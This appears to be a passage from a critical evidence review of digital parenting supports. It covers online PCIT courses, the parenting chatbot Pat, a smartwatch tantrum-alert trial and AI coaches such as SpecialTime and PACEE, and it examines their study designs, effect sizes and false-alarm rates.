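An online course without a therapist can still give parents someone to write to or call. *The Family Check-Up Online* cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Spencer and colleagues of 28 studies of online parenting programmes. The programmes reduced children's problem behaviour and anxiety and improved parenting, and the effects were about as large without clinical support as with it. The paper also cites research in which support made parents engage more and improved some outcomes, such as parents' stress.

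Jent and colleagues describe the effects on children's behaviour as small to moderate across several meta-analyses. *A Systematic Review of Guided, Parent-Led Digital Interventions for Preadolescent Children* gives a much larger average effect of d = 0.87 across 13 studies of programmes with human guidance. But that figure compares children before and after the programme, not with a control group.

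Effects on parents vary even more. *The Use of Noncommercial Parent-Focused mHealth Interventions for Behavioral Problems in Youth* found that parents improved more than control groups in all seven randomised trials it reviewed. In one trial, parents' confidence rose only slightly (d = 0.13), but in another, their depression fell by more than two standard deviations, which is too large to take at face value. Researchers don't always check whether children benefit. *Parenting in the Digital Age* found that only 6 of 13 studies of digital programmes for parents of young children in poorer countries assessed the children's development.

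Saar, Brandes and Baumel (2025), in *Does human support add value to persuasive design-based digital mental health interventions?*, provide the closest comparison of the same course with and without a supporter. Their Israeli study tested Benevolent Parenting, a course for parents of children aged three to seven with behaviour problems. The software texts parents a tip shortly before they collect their child from childcare, asks each day whether they used the week's skill, and responds to their answers. In an earlier trial, 69 per cent of parents given this version finished every module, compared with 28 per cent of those given a plainer one. Children's behaviour also improved more with this version. Good software can therefore provide some of the encouragement that a person would otherwise give.

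Saar and colleagues then matched 38 parents who had used the course alone with 38 from a later study who also had support from a psychologist. The supported parents sent the psychologist six messages on average and spent about nine minutes on the phone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many finished all the modules (82 per cent alone, 76 per cent with support) or in how much parenting and children's behaviour improved.

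A study with 38 pairs could easily miss a modest benefit. It also included only parents who had completed the final questionnaire, which left out most of the parents whom a supporter might have kept from quitting. This exclusion inflates the completion rate. The 31 parents who finished the course alone make up 82 per cent of the matched group, but only 69 per cent of the 45 who originally had access.

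Two smaller projects suggest that human support helps. In *Exploring Engagement with the Online 'Parenting with Anxiety' Intervention*, 12 of the 15 parents without a therapist's support never logged in, and only one finished the course. Parents with support did much more, but the researchers recruited them differently, so they may have been keener from the start. *Using a Mobile App to Support Parents of Children with Behavior Problems* describes two studies of an app called Treks. Children's behaviour improved significantly only in the study where parents first had a consultation, but all the children in that study were autistic, so the difference may not be due to the consultation.

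A larger trial could settle this. *Novel Smartphone App and Supportive Accountability* (Lindhiem, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign 324 parents of children aged five to eight to a parenting app, the same app with a coach, or a mindfulness app.

### PCIT with nobody watching

Pocket PCIT Online is a free four-week course without a coach. Its 17 short modules use text, videos and quizzes to teach the skills of both phases of PCIT. Parents then practise with their child each day and report once a week how often they did so. They decide for themselves when they have met PCIT's standard for mastery, instead of having a therapist count their skills.

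Jent and colleagues followed everyone who signed up over five years. Of the 1,234 parents who completed the first questionnaires, 393 reported practising at least once and 204 (16.5 per cent) counted as completers, which required only reporting one piece of homework and filling in the final questionnaires. Face-to-face parent training also loses about half of its families, according to a meta-analysis the researchers cite, but they put average retention across digital programmes at only 6 per cent.

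Parents who completed the programme reported that their children behaved well more often than before (d = 0.87). They also reported less distress about being a parent (d = 0.30) and less conflict at home (d = 0.35). About 36 per cent saw a clinically significant improvement in their child's behaviour, and 42 per cent saw no clinical change.

The d of 0.87 matches the pooled effect of full PCIT, but the pooled effect came from comparisons with control groups, and the Pocket PCIT study had none. Parents tend to look for help when their child's behaviour is at its worst, so some of these children would probably have improved anyway. Jent and colleagues argue that the change was larger than a month of natural recovery would bring, but they can't rule out that the parents who returned were those for whom the course had worked. They also didn't ask whether families were getting other help.

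The 73 children with a clinically significant improvement represent about 6 per cent of the families who began the course. The true share may be higher, because parents could use the course without returning the questionnaires. Hosting the website for the whole study cost $1,895, or about $26 for each child who improved, excluding development costs. At that price, the course is still worth offering, as long as no one mistakes it for PCIT. The course may also miss the families who need it most, since 77 per cent of the parents had a university degree, compared with about 35 per cent of American adults.

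### Pat, a chatbot between group meetings

Parents can also get parenting advice by text without any AI. *A brief mindfulness‐ and compassion‐based parenting programme delivered via instant messaging* reports two randomised trials in which a course sent through a messaging app slightly reduced parents' stress. A chatbot can also respond to what a parent writes.

Pat is a generative AI chatbot for parents in a therapist-led training programme. Between weekly online group meetings, it teaches modules the therapist assigned, rehearses situations with the parent, sends reminders and answers questions at any hour. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Bunge, 2026) reports on 88 caregivers in Argentina and Paraguay whose children were aged 3 to 14, averaging eight. The paper's listed affiliations include ParenteAI, the company behind Pat.

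By week eight, the 43 parents who answered the survey had exchanged an average of 726 messages with Pat and started about ten optional chats for help in the moment or with questions about the programme. They were satisfied, and most would recommend the programme. Therapeutic alliance is how far a client and therapist agree on goals and tasks and how strong their bond is. Parents rated their alliance with Pat at about 4.1 out of 5 throughout.

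None of this shows that Pat improved anyone's parenting. A father might send 700 messages because the advice works, because it doesn't, or because his therapist assigned the modules. Satisfaction ratings are no better evidence. Parents who completed Pocket PCIT rated how much they liked it at 4.4 out of 5, although many of them saw no clinical change in their child.

The alliance score is higher than the roughly 3.8 that Bunge cites from a study of human psychotherapy. The parents also met a human therapist and other parents every week, which Bunge acknowledges may have raised their ratings of Pat. The higher score therefore may not mean that they felt closer to the chatbot than most patients feel to their therapists.

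Satisfaction with the programme also rose from 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5 between weeks four and eight. But 59 of the 88 parents answered only once, so the later answers came largely from different parents, and unhappy ones may have stopped answering. The study had no control group and did not measure parenting skills or observe the children. Bunge presents the results as evidence that the programme is feasible and acceptable, not that it works.

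Bunge describes an earlier study that comes closer to testing whether Pat works. It combined Pat with four therapist sessions, without random assignment, and found fewer behavioural and emotional problems in children and less depression, anxiety and stress in parents. Those results can't separate Pat's effect from the therapist's either. Bunge proposes isolating Pat's effect by comparing parents' groups with and without it.

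Even if Pat's advice is good, its timing depends on the parent. Ten chats in eight weeks is little more than one a week, so a family with daily outbursts would handle most of them without Pat. Pat's advice also relies only on what the parent reports. If the father in the kitchen writes that his son "screamed over nothing" and leaves out that the boy's sister had been gloating, he may get sensible advice about the wrong problem.

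### What parents can learn unobserved

A course can explain labelled praise, which names what the child did well, show the steps of a time-out on video, and help a father plan what to say the next time his son loses a game. It can remind him of the plan on the way home. A chatbot can also ask him to type what he would say and point out if his praise doesn't name anything the boy did. Software can teach these skills on a quiet evening, at almost no cost per family.

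Parents have much more trouble correcting mistakes they don't know they are making. A father may not notice that he has phrased a description as a question, or hear the irritation in his voice. Pocket PCIT requires him to count his own praises while playing, which he can't do reliably. If he misses his child's quiet bid for comfort, he can't report it to a chatbot or a supporter, but someone watching could point it out.

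Research on human support hasn't tested how much being observed matters to parents' progress. The psychologist in the Israeli study encouraged and advised parents but never watched them with their children, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence about the value of observation. Jent and colleagues call for a randomised trial of Pocket PCIT with and without coaching and feedback on parents' skills, which would test this directly.

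Software can now analyse speech during play, so the observer doesn't have to be present, or even human. A simpler option is for parents to film themselves for a therapist to watch later. Parents in the trial by Jones and colleagues did this while practising at home, and they typically rated it as very easy and useful.

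## Alerts to parents from a child's smartwatch

An online course or a chatbot can help only after a parent has opened it, which few parents will do while a child is screaming. A sensor on the child could prompt the parent instead. *Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy* (Romanowicz, Saliba and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a randomised trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Children wore a smartwatch, and in one group a phone app warned the parents when the child's heart rate suggested that a tantrum was coming. Press coverage said that the alerts roughly halved the length of tantrums, a result based on logs that the parents kept themselves. It also misreported a four-second figure as the time within which parents responded to the alerts.

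### From the wrist to the phone

The watch was a Garmin vivosmart 4, an ordinary fitness tracker. It sent the child's heart rate to the parent's phone, where software averaged it over ten minutes. If the average was between 105 and 129 beats per minute at any time from 7 am to 8 pm, the phone displayed a warning that prompted the parent to turn to the child and use skills from PCIT, which every family in the trial was learning. Three reminders to check the alert followed, twenty minutes apart. The child doesn't have to look at a screen or use an app, as Saliba, Drapeau and colleagues (2023) point out in the trial's protocol, *PISTACHIo (PreemptIon of diSrupTive behAvior in CHIldren)*.

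In an earlier study, the researchers used machine learning to look for warning signs, but the rule in the trial consisted of two numbers. Mayo Clinic's press release describes an app that also responds to changes in movement or sleep, but Romanowicz and colleagues describe a trigger based on heart rate alone.

A ten-minute average responds slowly. Suppose the boy in the kitchen has a heart rate of 95 during the board game, and it jumps to 140 when he loses. The average takes a little over two minutes to reach 105, and by then his father has already heard the screaming. Most tantrums end within five minutes. The alert could give advance warning only of a tantrum that builds gradually, as when a tired child gets more and more wound up before dinner. The researchers may not always have meant the alert to come before the tantrum. The trial's registry entry, Mayo Clinic's *Monitoring of Sleep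 and Behavior of Children 3-7 Years Old*, describes messages "during tantrums", while the published article describes warnings of impending ones.

The parent's phone received nothing from the child's watch when the two were out of wireless range. Even with the smallest band, the watch was too big for a young child's wrist, which can make its readings less accurate.

### Where 105 and 129 came from

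The two numbers come from a study of ten children aged seven to ten who were in hospital for disruptive behaviour. Romanowicz, Croarkin and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Identifies Smartwatch-Based Physiological Biomarker for Predicting Disruptive Behavior in Children*, had nurses record around the clock whether each child was calm, playful or disruptive. An algorithm then looked for patterns in the child's average heart rate over the previous hour and sleep the night before. It produced a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions:

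- If the heart rate was above 129, there was a 71 per cent chance that the child was playful.
- If it was below 105 and the child had had at least seven hours of light sleep, there was a 67 per cent chance of a disruptive outburst in the next hour.
- In all other cases, the child was probably calm.

According to this tree, a child with a heart rate between 105 and 129 was probably calm, yet the trial used that range as its warning sign. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care*, an independent review, also describes a lower heart rate, combined with long light sleep, as the sign of risk in the hospital study. In the trial article, Romanowicz and colleagues cite the hospital study as the basis for their range but don't explain the difference. They may have reasoned that a rate above 105 is raised and a rate above 129 means the child is running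 around, which is plausible but doesn't match the tree.

The researchers trained the tree on only 29 outbursts, all from two children and all severe enough for staff to restrain the child physically. Its accuracy of 81 per cent is only slightly better than labelling every hour "calm" would have achieved. The data included 267 calm hours, 47 playful hours and the 29 outbursts, so if each outburst is counted as an hour, the "calm" label would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

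The trial then used these thresholds for younger children at home, and averaged heart rate over ten minutes instead of sixty. Younger children's hearts beat faster, so an active four-year-old may spend much of an ordinary day between 105 and 129 beats per minute. Half the children in the trial took stimulants, which can also raise the heart rate. In their 2023 article, Romanowicz and colleagues wrote that the thresholds still needed testing outside hospital.

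### What the trial found

The researchers screened 218 children and randomly assigned 50 of them, aged three to seven, to PCIT with or without alerts. All the children had serious behaviour problems, and about half had ADHD. The researchers gave every child a watch and offered every family twelve sessions of PCIT. Parents in the comparison group received only general messages about well-being, such as reminders to stand or move.

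| | PCIT with alerts | PCIT without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Children randomised | 28 | 22 |
| Completed all twelve sessions | 21 | 16 |
| Median time wearing the watch (completers) | 79.6% | 71.5% |
| Tantrums that parents logged | 573 | 359 |
| Average length of a tantrum | 10.4 minutes | 22.1 minutes |
| Logged tantrums per child randomised | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| Logged tantrum time per child randomised | 213 minutes | 361 minutes |

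The last two rows follow from the other figures by simple arithmetic.

The trial mainly tested whether young children would keep the watch on. The 37 who completed treatment wore it for a median of 75.7 per cent of the time, above the researchers' target of 70 per cent. The researchers had predicted that at least 70 per cent of the enrolled children would reach that target, but the article reports medians instead of the share of children who did. About a quarter of the 46 who started therapy wore the watch 66.5 per cent of the time or less, so the result must have been close. The trial still shows that most young children with serious behaviour problems will tolerate a watch for three or four months.

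Children's behaviour scores did not differ significantly between the groups. On the parent-rated ECBI, the score for how often problems occurred changed by about 14 percentage points more with alerts, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, −1 to 29, included zero. A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect, especially when both groups were getting an effective therapy. Sleep scores were almost the same in both groups.

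### What happened in four seconds

Romanowicz and colleagues measured parents' response time from the alert to when the parent opened the notification, and the median was 3.65 seconds. Mayo Clinic's press release turned this into a claim that the alerts "helped parents intervene within four seconds". The Independent's *Can a smartwatch stop a tantrum in its tracks?* then reported that parents responded to early signs of distress in four seconds on average.

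The father in the kitchen could open a notification in four seconds without moving, but he would still have to take the pan off the heat, reach his son and decide what to say. Nobody in the trial measured when parents reached their children or observed what they did there. Opening the message also means looking at a phone, which has its own drawbacks.

The median of 3.65 seconds is still useful because it shows that parents noticed alerts and opened them quickly. But it excludes alerts that parents never opened, and the article doesn't report how many alerts were sent or what share parents opened. The median would mean much less if parents ignored half of the alerts.

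### Did the alerts shorten tantrums?

The difference in tantrum length is the trial's most striking result. The press release describes it as a shortening of "severe tantrums", but the averages cover every tantrum that parents logged.

Parents with alerts logged more tantrums, possibly because the alerts made them notice more. A father who has just received an alert will notice two minutes of whining that he would otherwise have forgotten by bedtime. If he logs it as a tantrum, the average tantrum length falls even though his son's tantrums haven't become shorter.

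A rough calculation shows how much of the difference this could explain. Suppose the alerts did nothing except lead parents to log about four extra episodes per child, each lasting two minutes. Each child would then have 16.3 tantrums averaging 22.1 minutes and 4.2 averaging two minutes:

(16.3 × 22.1 + 4.2 × 2) ÷ 20.5 ≈ 18 minutes

The extra entries would lower the average from 22.1 to about 18 minutes, only about a third of the way to 10.4. Parents with alerts also logged about 40 per cent less total tantrum time per child, and extra brief entries cannot reduce a total.

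But the alerts could have distorted the logs in a larger way. Parents in the alert group logged 573 tantrums, 326 after an alert and 247 without one. If the 326 had all lasted two minutes and the 247 had averaged 22.1 minutes, the overall average would have been 10.7 minutes, very close to the real figure. Each child would then have had about nine ordinary tantrums instead of sixteen. The alerts might have prevented the other seven, or parents might have come to rely on the alerts and stopped logging tantrums that didn't trigger one. Separate averages for tantrums with and without an alert would help distinguish these explanations, but the article doesn't give them.

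#### Other reasons for caution

Parents judged for themselves when a tantrum began and ended. The researchers tested whether parents could guess their group and considered the blinding satisfactory. Even so, receiving tantrum warnings rather than reminders to stand up could have affected how parents timed tantrums.

Some families logged many tantrums, so a few children could have driven the result. For example, one child with thirty hour-long tantrums would account for 1,800 of the roughly 7,900 minutes logged in the comparison group. Romanowicz and colleagues describe a model for average tantrum length that allows for repeated tantrums by the same child. But they also report that the odds of a tantrum lasting at least 15 minutes were 3.66 times as high without alerts, and the test behind that figure treats all 932 tantrums as unrelated. Its confidence interval (2.72 to 4.95) is therefore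 too narrow.

The groups also differed by chance. Half of the parents in the alert group had studied beyond a four-year degree, compared with 2 of 22 in the other group. Better-educated parents might log brief tantrums more conscientiously or learn PCIT skills faster, and the analysis didn't adjust for education. All five autistic children were in the alert group. The article doesn't report how long tantrums lasted before treatment, so the groups may have differed in tantrum length from the start.

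Romanowicz treated every family herself. She did not know which families received alerts, so she probably didn't favour one group, but the results may not carry over to other therapists.

Parents' accounts are encouraging, but they also leave it unclear how much of the improvement came from the alerts and how much from the therapy. Mayo Clinic published an interview with the family of Ethan Staal, a boy with ADHD who used to need close to an hour to calm down. His mother said that with the alerts, they could help him recover in five to ten minutes. Ethan's parents had also learned PCIT in the same months.

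#### The missing comparison

The trial can't show whether the timing of the alerts mattered, because no parents received the same prompts at random times. PCIT teaches parents to give a child warm attention when nothing is wrong, so prompting the father several times a day to spend a moment with his son might have reduced tantrums even without the watch.

The researchers originally planned a comparison closer to this. In their protocol, the other group would receive relaxation messages at random times, including reminders to practise deep breathing with the child. The published article instead describes messages about standing and moving, which have nothing to do with the child. A difference between the groups could therefore come from merely reminding parents of the child.

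Researchers could test the timing by having the software randomly withhold half of the alerts it would normally send when a child's heart rate reached the threshold, then comparing what happened in the next half hour with and without an alert. That would show how often a tantrum follows the signal when nobody intervenes and whether an alert changes the outcome. Mayo Clinic's later study of the watch with remote PCIT, registered as *A Study of Internet Delivered Parent Child Interaction Therapy*, can't show either, because it enrolled only five participants and had no comparison group.

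### How many alerts would be false?

Tantrums take up a small part of the day, so even a fairly accurate detector would give mostly false alerts. The following example is hypothetical because the trial's article doesn't report how accurate its alerts were.

The thirteen hours from 7 am to 8 pm contain 78 ten-minute windows. Suppose a child has one tantrum a day, which falls within one window and leaves 77 without a tantrum. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it gives an alert for 80 per cent of tantrums, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it stays silent in 90 per cent of the other windows. On an average day it gives:

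- 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 true alerts
- 77 × 0.1 = 7.7 false alerts

That is 7.7 false alerts and 0.8 true alerts for every tantrum, so the chance that an alert is followed by a tantrum is 0.8 ÷ 8.5, or about 9 per cent. Over ten days, the father would get 77 false alerts and eight true ones, and the detector would miss two tantrums.

Families in the trial logged fewer tantrums than this. Twenty tantrums per child over twelve weeks is about one every four days, which makes the ratio much worse:

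| Specificity | False alerts per true alert, one tantrum a day | False alerts per true alert, one tantrum every four days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.6 | 38.9 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 19.4 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 3.9 |

Raising the sensitivity barely lowers the ratio of false alerts to true ones. In a family with one tantrum a day, a detector that caught every tantrum but kept a specificity of 90 per cent would still give 7.7 false alerts for each true one.

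Some of these alerts would look false only because the father sat down with his son and the boy settled before a tantrum began. Others would be false but harmless, leading only to a few minutes of friendly attention. But a parent who has found a contented child the last nine times may stop checking, or may start treating an excited boy as if he were about to have a tantrum. Saliba and colleagues recognise in their protocol that frequent requests from a phone can intrude on family life and arrive at bad moments.

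Watches can do much better at detecting events with a distinctive physical pattern. A convulsion shakes the arm in a way that few other activities do, whereas a racing heart can come from anger, a fever or a game of tag. HealthDay's *Smartwatch App Accurately Detects Major Epileptic Seizures* (2026) describes a study of EpiWatch, an app that detected 46 of 47 convulsive seizures with about one false alarm every 12 days. EpiWatch's developer paid for the study, and the patients were in hospital. Many of the false alarms came during repetitive movements, such as playing video games.

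### Predicting distress from the body

Researchers have had somewhat more success with other signals, mostly in autistic children and teenagers with severe behaviour problems. They usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a moment before an outburst than to an ordinary moment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

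*Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents*, a review, describes a study of 20 autistic young people in which a wristband predicted aggression one minute ahead. The AUC was 0.71 for a single model for everyone and 0.84 for models fitted to each person. In a later study of 70 participants, the AUC was 0.80 three minutes ahead. Besides the pulse, these models used movement and, in the later study, skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The gain from personal models suggests that fixed limits of 105 and 129 for all children are a poor choice.

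In *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting*, Kartha, Anderson and colleagues (2026) predicted episodes up to ten minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.78. Nine boys and young men aged 10 to 21 wore sensors for about 111 hours of ordinary lessons. The sensors measured movement, skin conductance and skin temperature, but not heart rate. Most of the roughly 2,000 episodes were repetitive movements and only about 100 were acts of aggression, so the result is little evidence of how well sensors would predict a four-year-old's anger at losing a game.

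Some published figures also overstate how well these models predict. Readings taken a few seconds apart are nearly identical, so a model can seem more accurate than it is when the test readings come from moments next to those used in training. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems*, a review of 13 studies, found that weak methods undermine many claims that the behavior can be predicted in advance.

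In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of emotional dysregulation and outbursts among youth with ADHD*, a study of young children in special education, skin conductance sometimes rose when observers had noted nothing unusual. The researchers suggest that the sensor may have picked up feelings that nobody could see. The rise may also have come from excitement or a warm room, and a parent who got an alert could not tell the cause.

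Watching the child may work at least as well as a smartwatch. Mascia, Frering and colleagues (2026), in *Wearables and behavioral coding show promise*, examined records from 45 children aged four to eight in a day programme for severe outbursts. The likelihood of an outburst was 6 per cent when staff saw no rough behaviour early in the day and 68 per cent when they saw two or more instances. Some of that behaviour may have happened during an outburst or just after it, which would exaggerate the link. The researchers collected sensor data from only four children, too few to show whether a sensor would add anything to what staff could see.

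*Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026) compares signals directly in 15 autistic children and teenagers, the youngest aged three. Clinicians provoked mild agitation, for example by taking away a favourite toy, which they returned at the first sign of distress. The children wore motion sensors in a shirt and a small microphone, and seven also wore a device on the wrist or ankle that measured pulse and skin conductance. With all the signals combined, the AUC was 0.72 when a clinician could first identify agitation on video, but 0.61 thirty seconds earlier. The researchers tested the model on stretches of each session that it had not been trained on, which avoids having near-identical readings in both the training and test data.

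Sound contributed most to that result, and the signals available from a watch alone did little better than chance. A microphone might therefore be a better sensor for a coach than a heart-rate monitor. But a father in the same room hears those sounds too, so an alert based on them would help mainly when he is elsewhere in the house or too busy to notice.

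## AI coaches that listen to parent and child

A sensor on a child's wrist shows at most that the child is worked up. A microphone also picks up what the parent says, so software can comment on the parent's response, much as a PCIT therapist does. Researchers have built several such coaches since 2019 and tried them during play, planned conversations and a timed LEGO game, but not during a tantrum at home.

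### From a scream to a piece of advice

The father in the kitchen crouches down and says, "You're cross because you wanted to win," while his son is still screaming. To coach the father, software has to capture the sound, work out who is speaking, transcribe the speech, decide what kind of remark he made, choose some advice and deliver it.

*SpecialTime* (Huber, Davis and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system with most of these parts. A parent practising PCIT at home pressed a button on a phone, played with the child for five minutes and watched a bar chart with running counts of praises, questions, commands and so on.

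Even recording the father clearly is difficult in the kitchen, because the phone is on the counter and the boy is far louder. Parents often lower their voices to calm a child, so this father may be hardest to hear when he is soothing the boy most effectively. A microphone near the father's mouth would help.

SpecialTime used pitch and other features of the voice to tell parent from child. It was more than 99 per cent accurate in a test on a collection of 50,000 utterances already labelled by speaker. A child screaming while a father talks is a different problem, because both voices are in the same stretch of sound. The system might also mistake a father for a child when he puts on a squeaky voice for a toy mouse.

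Li and colleagues had this problem with their robot, MiRo-E, whose speech recogniser could not distinguish between speakers. At one point the robot addressed a father, his daughter answered first, and the robot kept talking as if she were him. The robot and the person it was talking to also sometimes spoke at the same time.

*AACessTalk* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a physical button to avoid much of the difficulty. Its tablet system is for autistic children who speak few words. Parent and child press the button to switch turns, so the system can always track whose turn it is. The child answers by choosing picture cards, so the system doesn't need to transcribe the child's speech. This design suits a conversation, but a screaming four-year-old will not wait for a turn.

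Speech recognisers work best on speech that resembles their training data. They tend to make more mistakes with regional dialects and with families that mix two languages. Young children are even harder to transcribe because they drop sounds and invent words. A recogniser may also transcribe crying as words.

The tests of these coaches reveal little about such cases. Li and colleagues worked at a Dutch university but set their speech recogniser to English and accepted only families in which parent and child both spoke English well. A system can avoid the problem by ignoring the words. TalkBetter, an earlier system described by Choi and colleagues, alerts parents who interrupt, speak too quickly or don't wait for an answer. To do this, it only has to detect who is speaking and when.

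Once SpecialTime had a transcript, it sorted each of the parent's sentences into one of eight DPICS categories. It first checked the pitch of the last half-second, and if the pitch was rising, it counted the sentence as a question regardless of the words. This rule catches questions phrased as statements, but it would also count a delighted "You did it!" as a question if the parent's voice rose at the end.

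For the remaining sentences, the software analysed single words and pairs of words, one sentence at a time. A reflection depends on the child's last sentence, so this method is poor at recognising one. Huber and colleagues found that the software missed more reflections than other kinds of remark, and suspected that the missing context was why.

The DPICS categories also limit what a coach can praise. A behaviour description must describe something an observer can see the child doing. "You're cross because you wanted to win" describes a feeling, so it would probably count as neutral talk. The father would then get no credit for it, even from a perfect DPICS classifier, although this kind of sentence is central to emotion coaching.

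SpecialTime gave counts but no advice. Newer systems use a large language model to write suggestions from the transcript, which can take the child's last sentence into account. But the transcript leaves out anything nobody said aloud, such as that there is broken glass on the floor, so people still make some of the important choices. PACEE's users tell it which stage the conversation has reached, and researchers decided when MiRo-E should step in.

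How well an AI coach delivers feedback depends partly on speed. SpecialTime processed audio in 30-second segments because of technical problems with live transcription. Parents in PCIT speak about once every four to six seconds, so each update covered about five to seven remarks, and a parent who saw the praise bar rise might not know which remark had raised it. In ordinary conversation, people take turns within about 300 milliseconds, according to research cited by Li and colleagues.

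Timing also matters. Huber and colleagues cite a study by Pina and colleagues of parents whose children had ADHD. Prompts were more useful just before stress had fully built up, when the parents were more open to suggestions. A coach that waits for a clear transcript of an argument may prompt the parent too late.

### How accurate was SpecialTime?

To teach the software the eight categories, Huber and colleagues needed labelled examples of what parents say. Therapists were unwilling to share real transcripts because of privacy, so 192 PCIT therapists made up 6,022 sentences that a parent might say, each to fit a particular category. The researchers trained the software on nine-tenths of these sentences and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth each time.

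The classifier put 78.3 per cent of the sentences in the right category. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 17 per cent of the time. Huber and colleagues consider the result acceptable because therapists who code live sessions agree with one another about 80 per cent of the time.

The comparison favours the software, because therapists reach 80 per cent agreement on real families, who mumble, interrupt and trail off, whereas the software was labelling tidy written sentences. Those are easier to label, since a therapist asked for an example of labelled praise will write an obvious one. In use, transcription errors also add to labelling errors. If the speech recogniser transcribed nine in ten sentences correctly and the software mislabelled all the others, accuracy would fall to about 70 per cent (0.9 × 0.783).

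A single accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally, though some matter more than others. If SpecialTime confuses two kinds of neutral chatter, nobody is worse off, but if it mislabels a neutral remark as a reflection, it rewards the parent for a skill the parent hasn't used.

Huber and colleagues invited ten parents in PCIT to join the pilot, and four agreed. Their children were three to six years old. Over three weeks, the parents completed 45 five-minute sessions in total, typically three each in the weeks they used the app. All four found the live feedback helpful, and three would have recommended the app to others.

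Average counts of labelled praise, reflection and behaviour description followed similar trends in the app and in therapists' records. But the app counted these skills during practice at home, and the therapists counted them during clinic sessions, so they never labelled the same speech. Parents learning PCIT would use more of the skills in both places, so the trends could be similar even if the app made many mistakes in each session.

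The parents noticed mistakes. One thought the app kept detecting negative talk where there was none, and so trusted it less. A parent also said that it didn't always recognise their voice and that it distracted the child. Huber and colleagues planned to try feedback only at the end of a session, and to tell parents which skills had gone well instead of showing exact counts. Both changes seem sensible. A parent can dismiss a doubtful number after the game more easily than a bar that moves during it.

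SpecialTime deleted the audio and the transcript as soon as it had labelled a sentence. This protected the family's privacy, but it also prevented the parent and the therapist from checking a disputed count later.

The maker of Happypillar, a commercial app for parents, says the app uses AI to listen to short play sessions and give parents feedback drawn from play therapy. In that account, the company doesn't say how often the app mistakes a parent's descriptive comment for a question.

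### Labels from video

A microphone can't pick up a child's request for comfort when the child makes it only with a look. Multimodal language models, which process images and sound as well as text, could in principle detect it. Shi and Choo (2025), in *Human–AI Alignment of Multimodal Large Language Models with Speech-Language Pathologists*, tested whether such models can judge video of parents and children as specialists do.

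Shi and Choo studied joint attention, in which a child and an adult focus on the same thing and the child shows awareness of sharing that focus. Three speech-language pathologists, therapists who treat communication problems, watched 26 YouTube videos of one adult with one child. They marked the moments when the child's joint attention was strong or poor, and everything else counted as moderate. Shi and Choo then cut the videos into five-second segments.

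The experts often disagreed. In one segment, a child playing with a toy aeroplane said they wanted to fly to the Bahamas, but did not look at the parent. One expert rated the child's joint attention as moderate and another as poor, because the child made no eye contact. The third rated it as strong, because the child clearly meant to communicate. Software that agreed perfectly with any one expert would have been wrong according to the other two.

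An earlier attempt gave models a definition of joint attention and asked them to find the strong and poor moments. It worked badly, mainly because the models failed to detect eye contact. Shi and Choo split the task into two steps. The model first described the child's gaze, actions and sounds, with an accuracy of up to 85 per cent. It then classified the segment from those descriptions alone, with an average precision of over 75 per cent against the experts' labels.

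These figures are promising, but few segments were labeled poor. Of the 615 segments on which at least two experts agreed, they rated 469 moderate and only ten poor. A coach would be most useful to a parent in segments like those ten, and ten examples are too few to show whether a model can recognize them. Poor segments were scarce partly because many of the videos came from specialists demonstrating good technique. Recordings of ordinary family life would contain more of them, but would also have worse camera angles.

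Joint attention during play is also very different from distress. Still, the two-step method would suit an AI that coaches parents of upset children, because a father could check a description such as "he looked at you and then hid his face" against what he saw, which he can't do with a score alone.

### PACEE against an ordinary chatbot

PACEE has had a fuller test than SpecialTime. Before building it, Mei and colleagues interviewed five kindergarten teachers and five parents, and watched five families try to talk about a difficult emotion. Parents often didn't know what to say, couldn't tell whether a talk had worked, and had trouble identifying what their children felt. PACEE has a module for each problem. The first offers suggestions during the conversation, following a version of Gottman's five steps. The second provides a report afterwards with comments on each step. The third is an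 emotional profile of the child that shows the parent's observations separately from the software's, so that the parent can see where they differ.

Parents found it interesting when PACEE's interpretation differed from their own. One mother had assumed her son was reluctant to go on stage because he was nervous, but PACEE suggested he had missed her support. Fourteen of the 16 parents in the study thought its analysis gave them a useful outside view. The other two doubted it could recognize subtle emotions or tell when a child wasn't being truthful. An inference from one short conversation can help a parent ask a better question, but it is weak evidence of what a child feels.

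Each of the 16 families came to a laboratory and had two conversations, one in which the parent used PACEE and one in which the parent used Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot that answers by voice. Parents saw the same five stages on the screen both times. One conversation was about not coming first and the other about performing on stage, and the researchers varied the order and which tool went with which topic. The study was for children aged three to six, but the youngest child who took part was four.

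| Average per conversation | PACEE | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 892 seconds | 560 seconds |
| Turns | 60 | 38 |
| Parent's words | 1,597 | 994 |
| Child's words | 370 | 165 |
| Parent's emotion words | 111 | 70 |
| Child's emotion words | 19 | 10 |
| Child's words per minute | 25 | 18 |
| Child's emotion words per 100 words | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The last two rows follow from the averages above them. All the other differences were statistically significant.

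The most impressive result is that the children said more than twice as much with PACEE. Longer conversations account for only part of the increase, since the children also spoke about 40 per cent more per minute. Parents talked at nearly the same rate in both conditions, at a little over 100 words a minute. PACEE's suggestions to ask open questions may have helped. One father said he would have been content with a one-word answer if PACEE hadn't reminded him to ask for more detail.

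Parents and children used more emotion words with PACEE than with the chatbot, but the increase was roughly proportional to how much more they talked overall. Emotion words made up about 7 per cent of what parents said in both conditions, and a slightly smaller share of what children said with PACEE. The increase is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for Mei and colleagues' interpretation that parents and children expressed emotions more openly.

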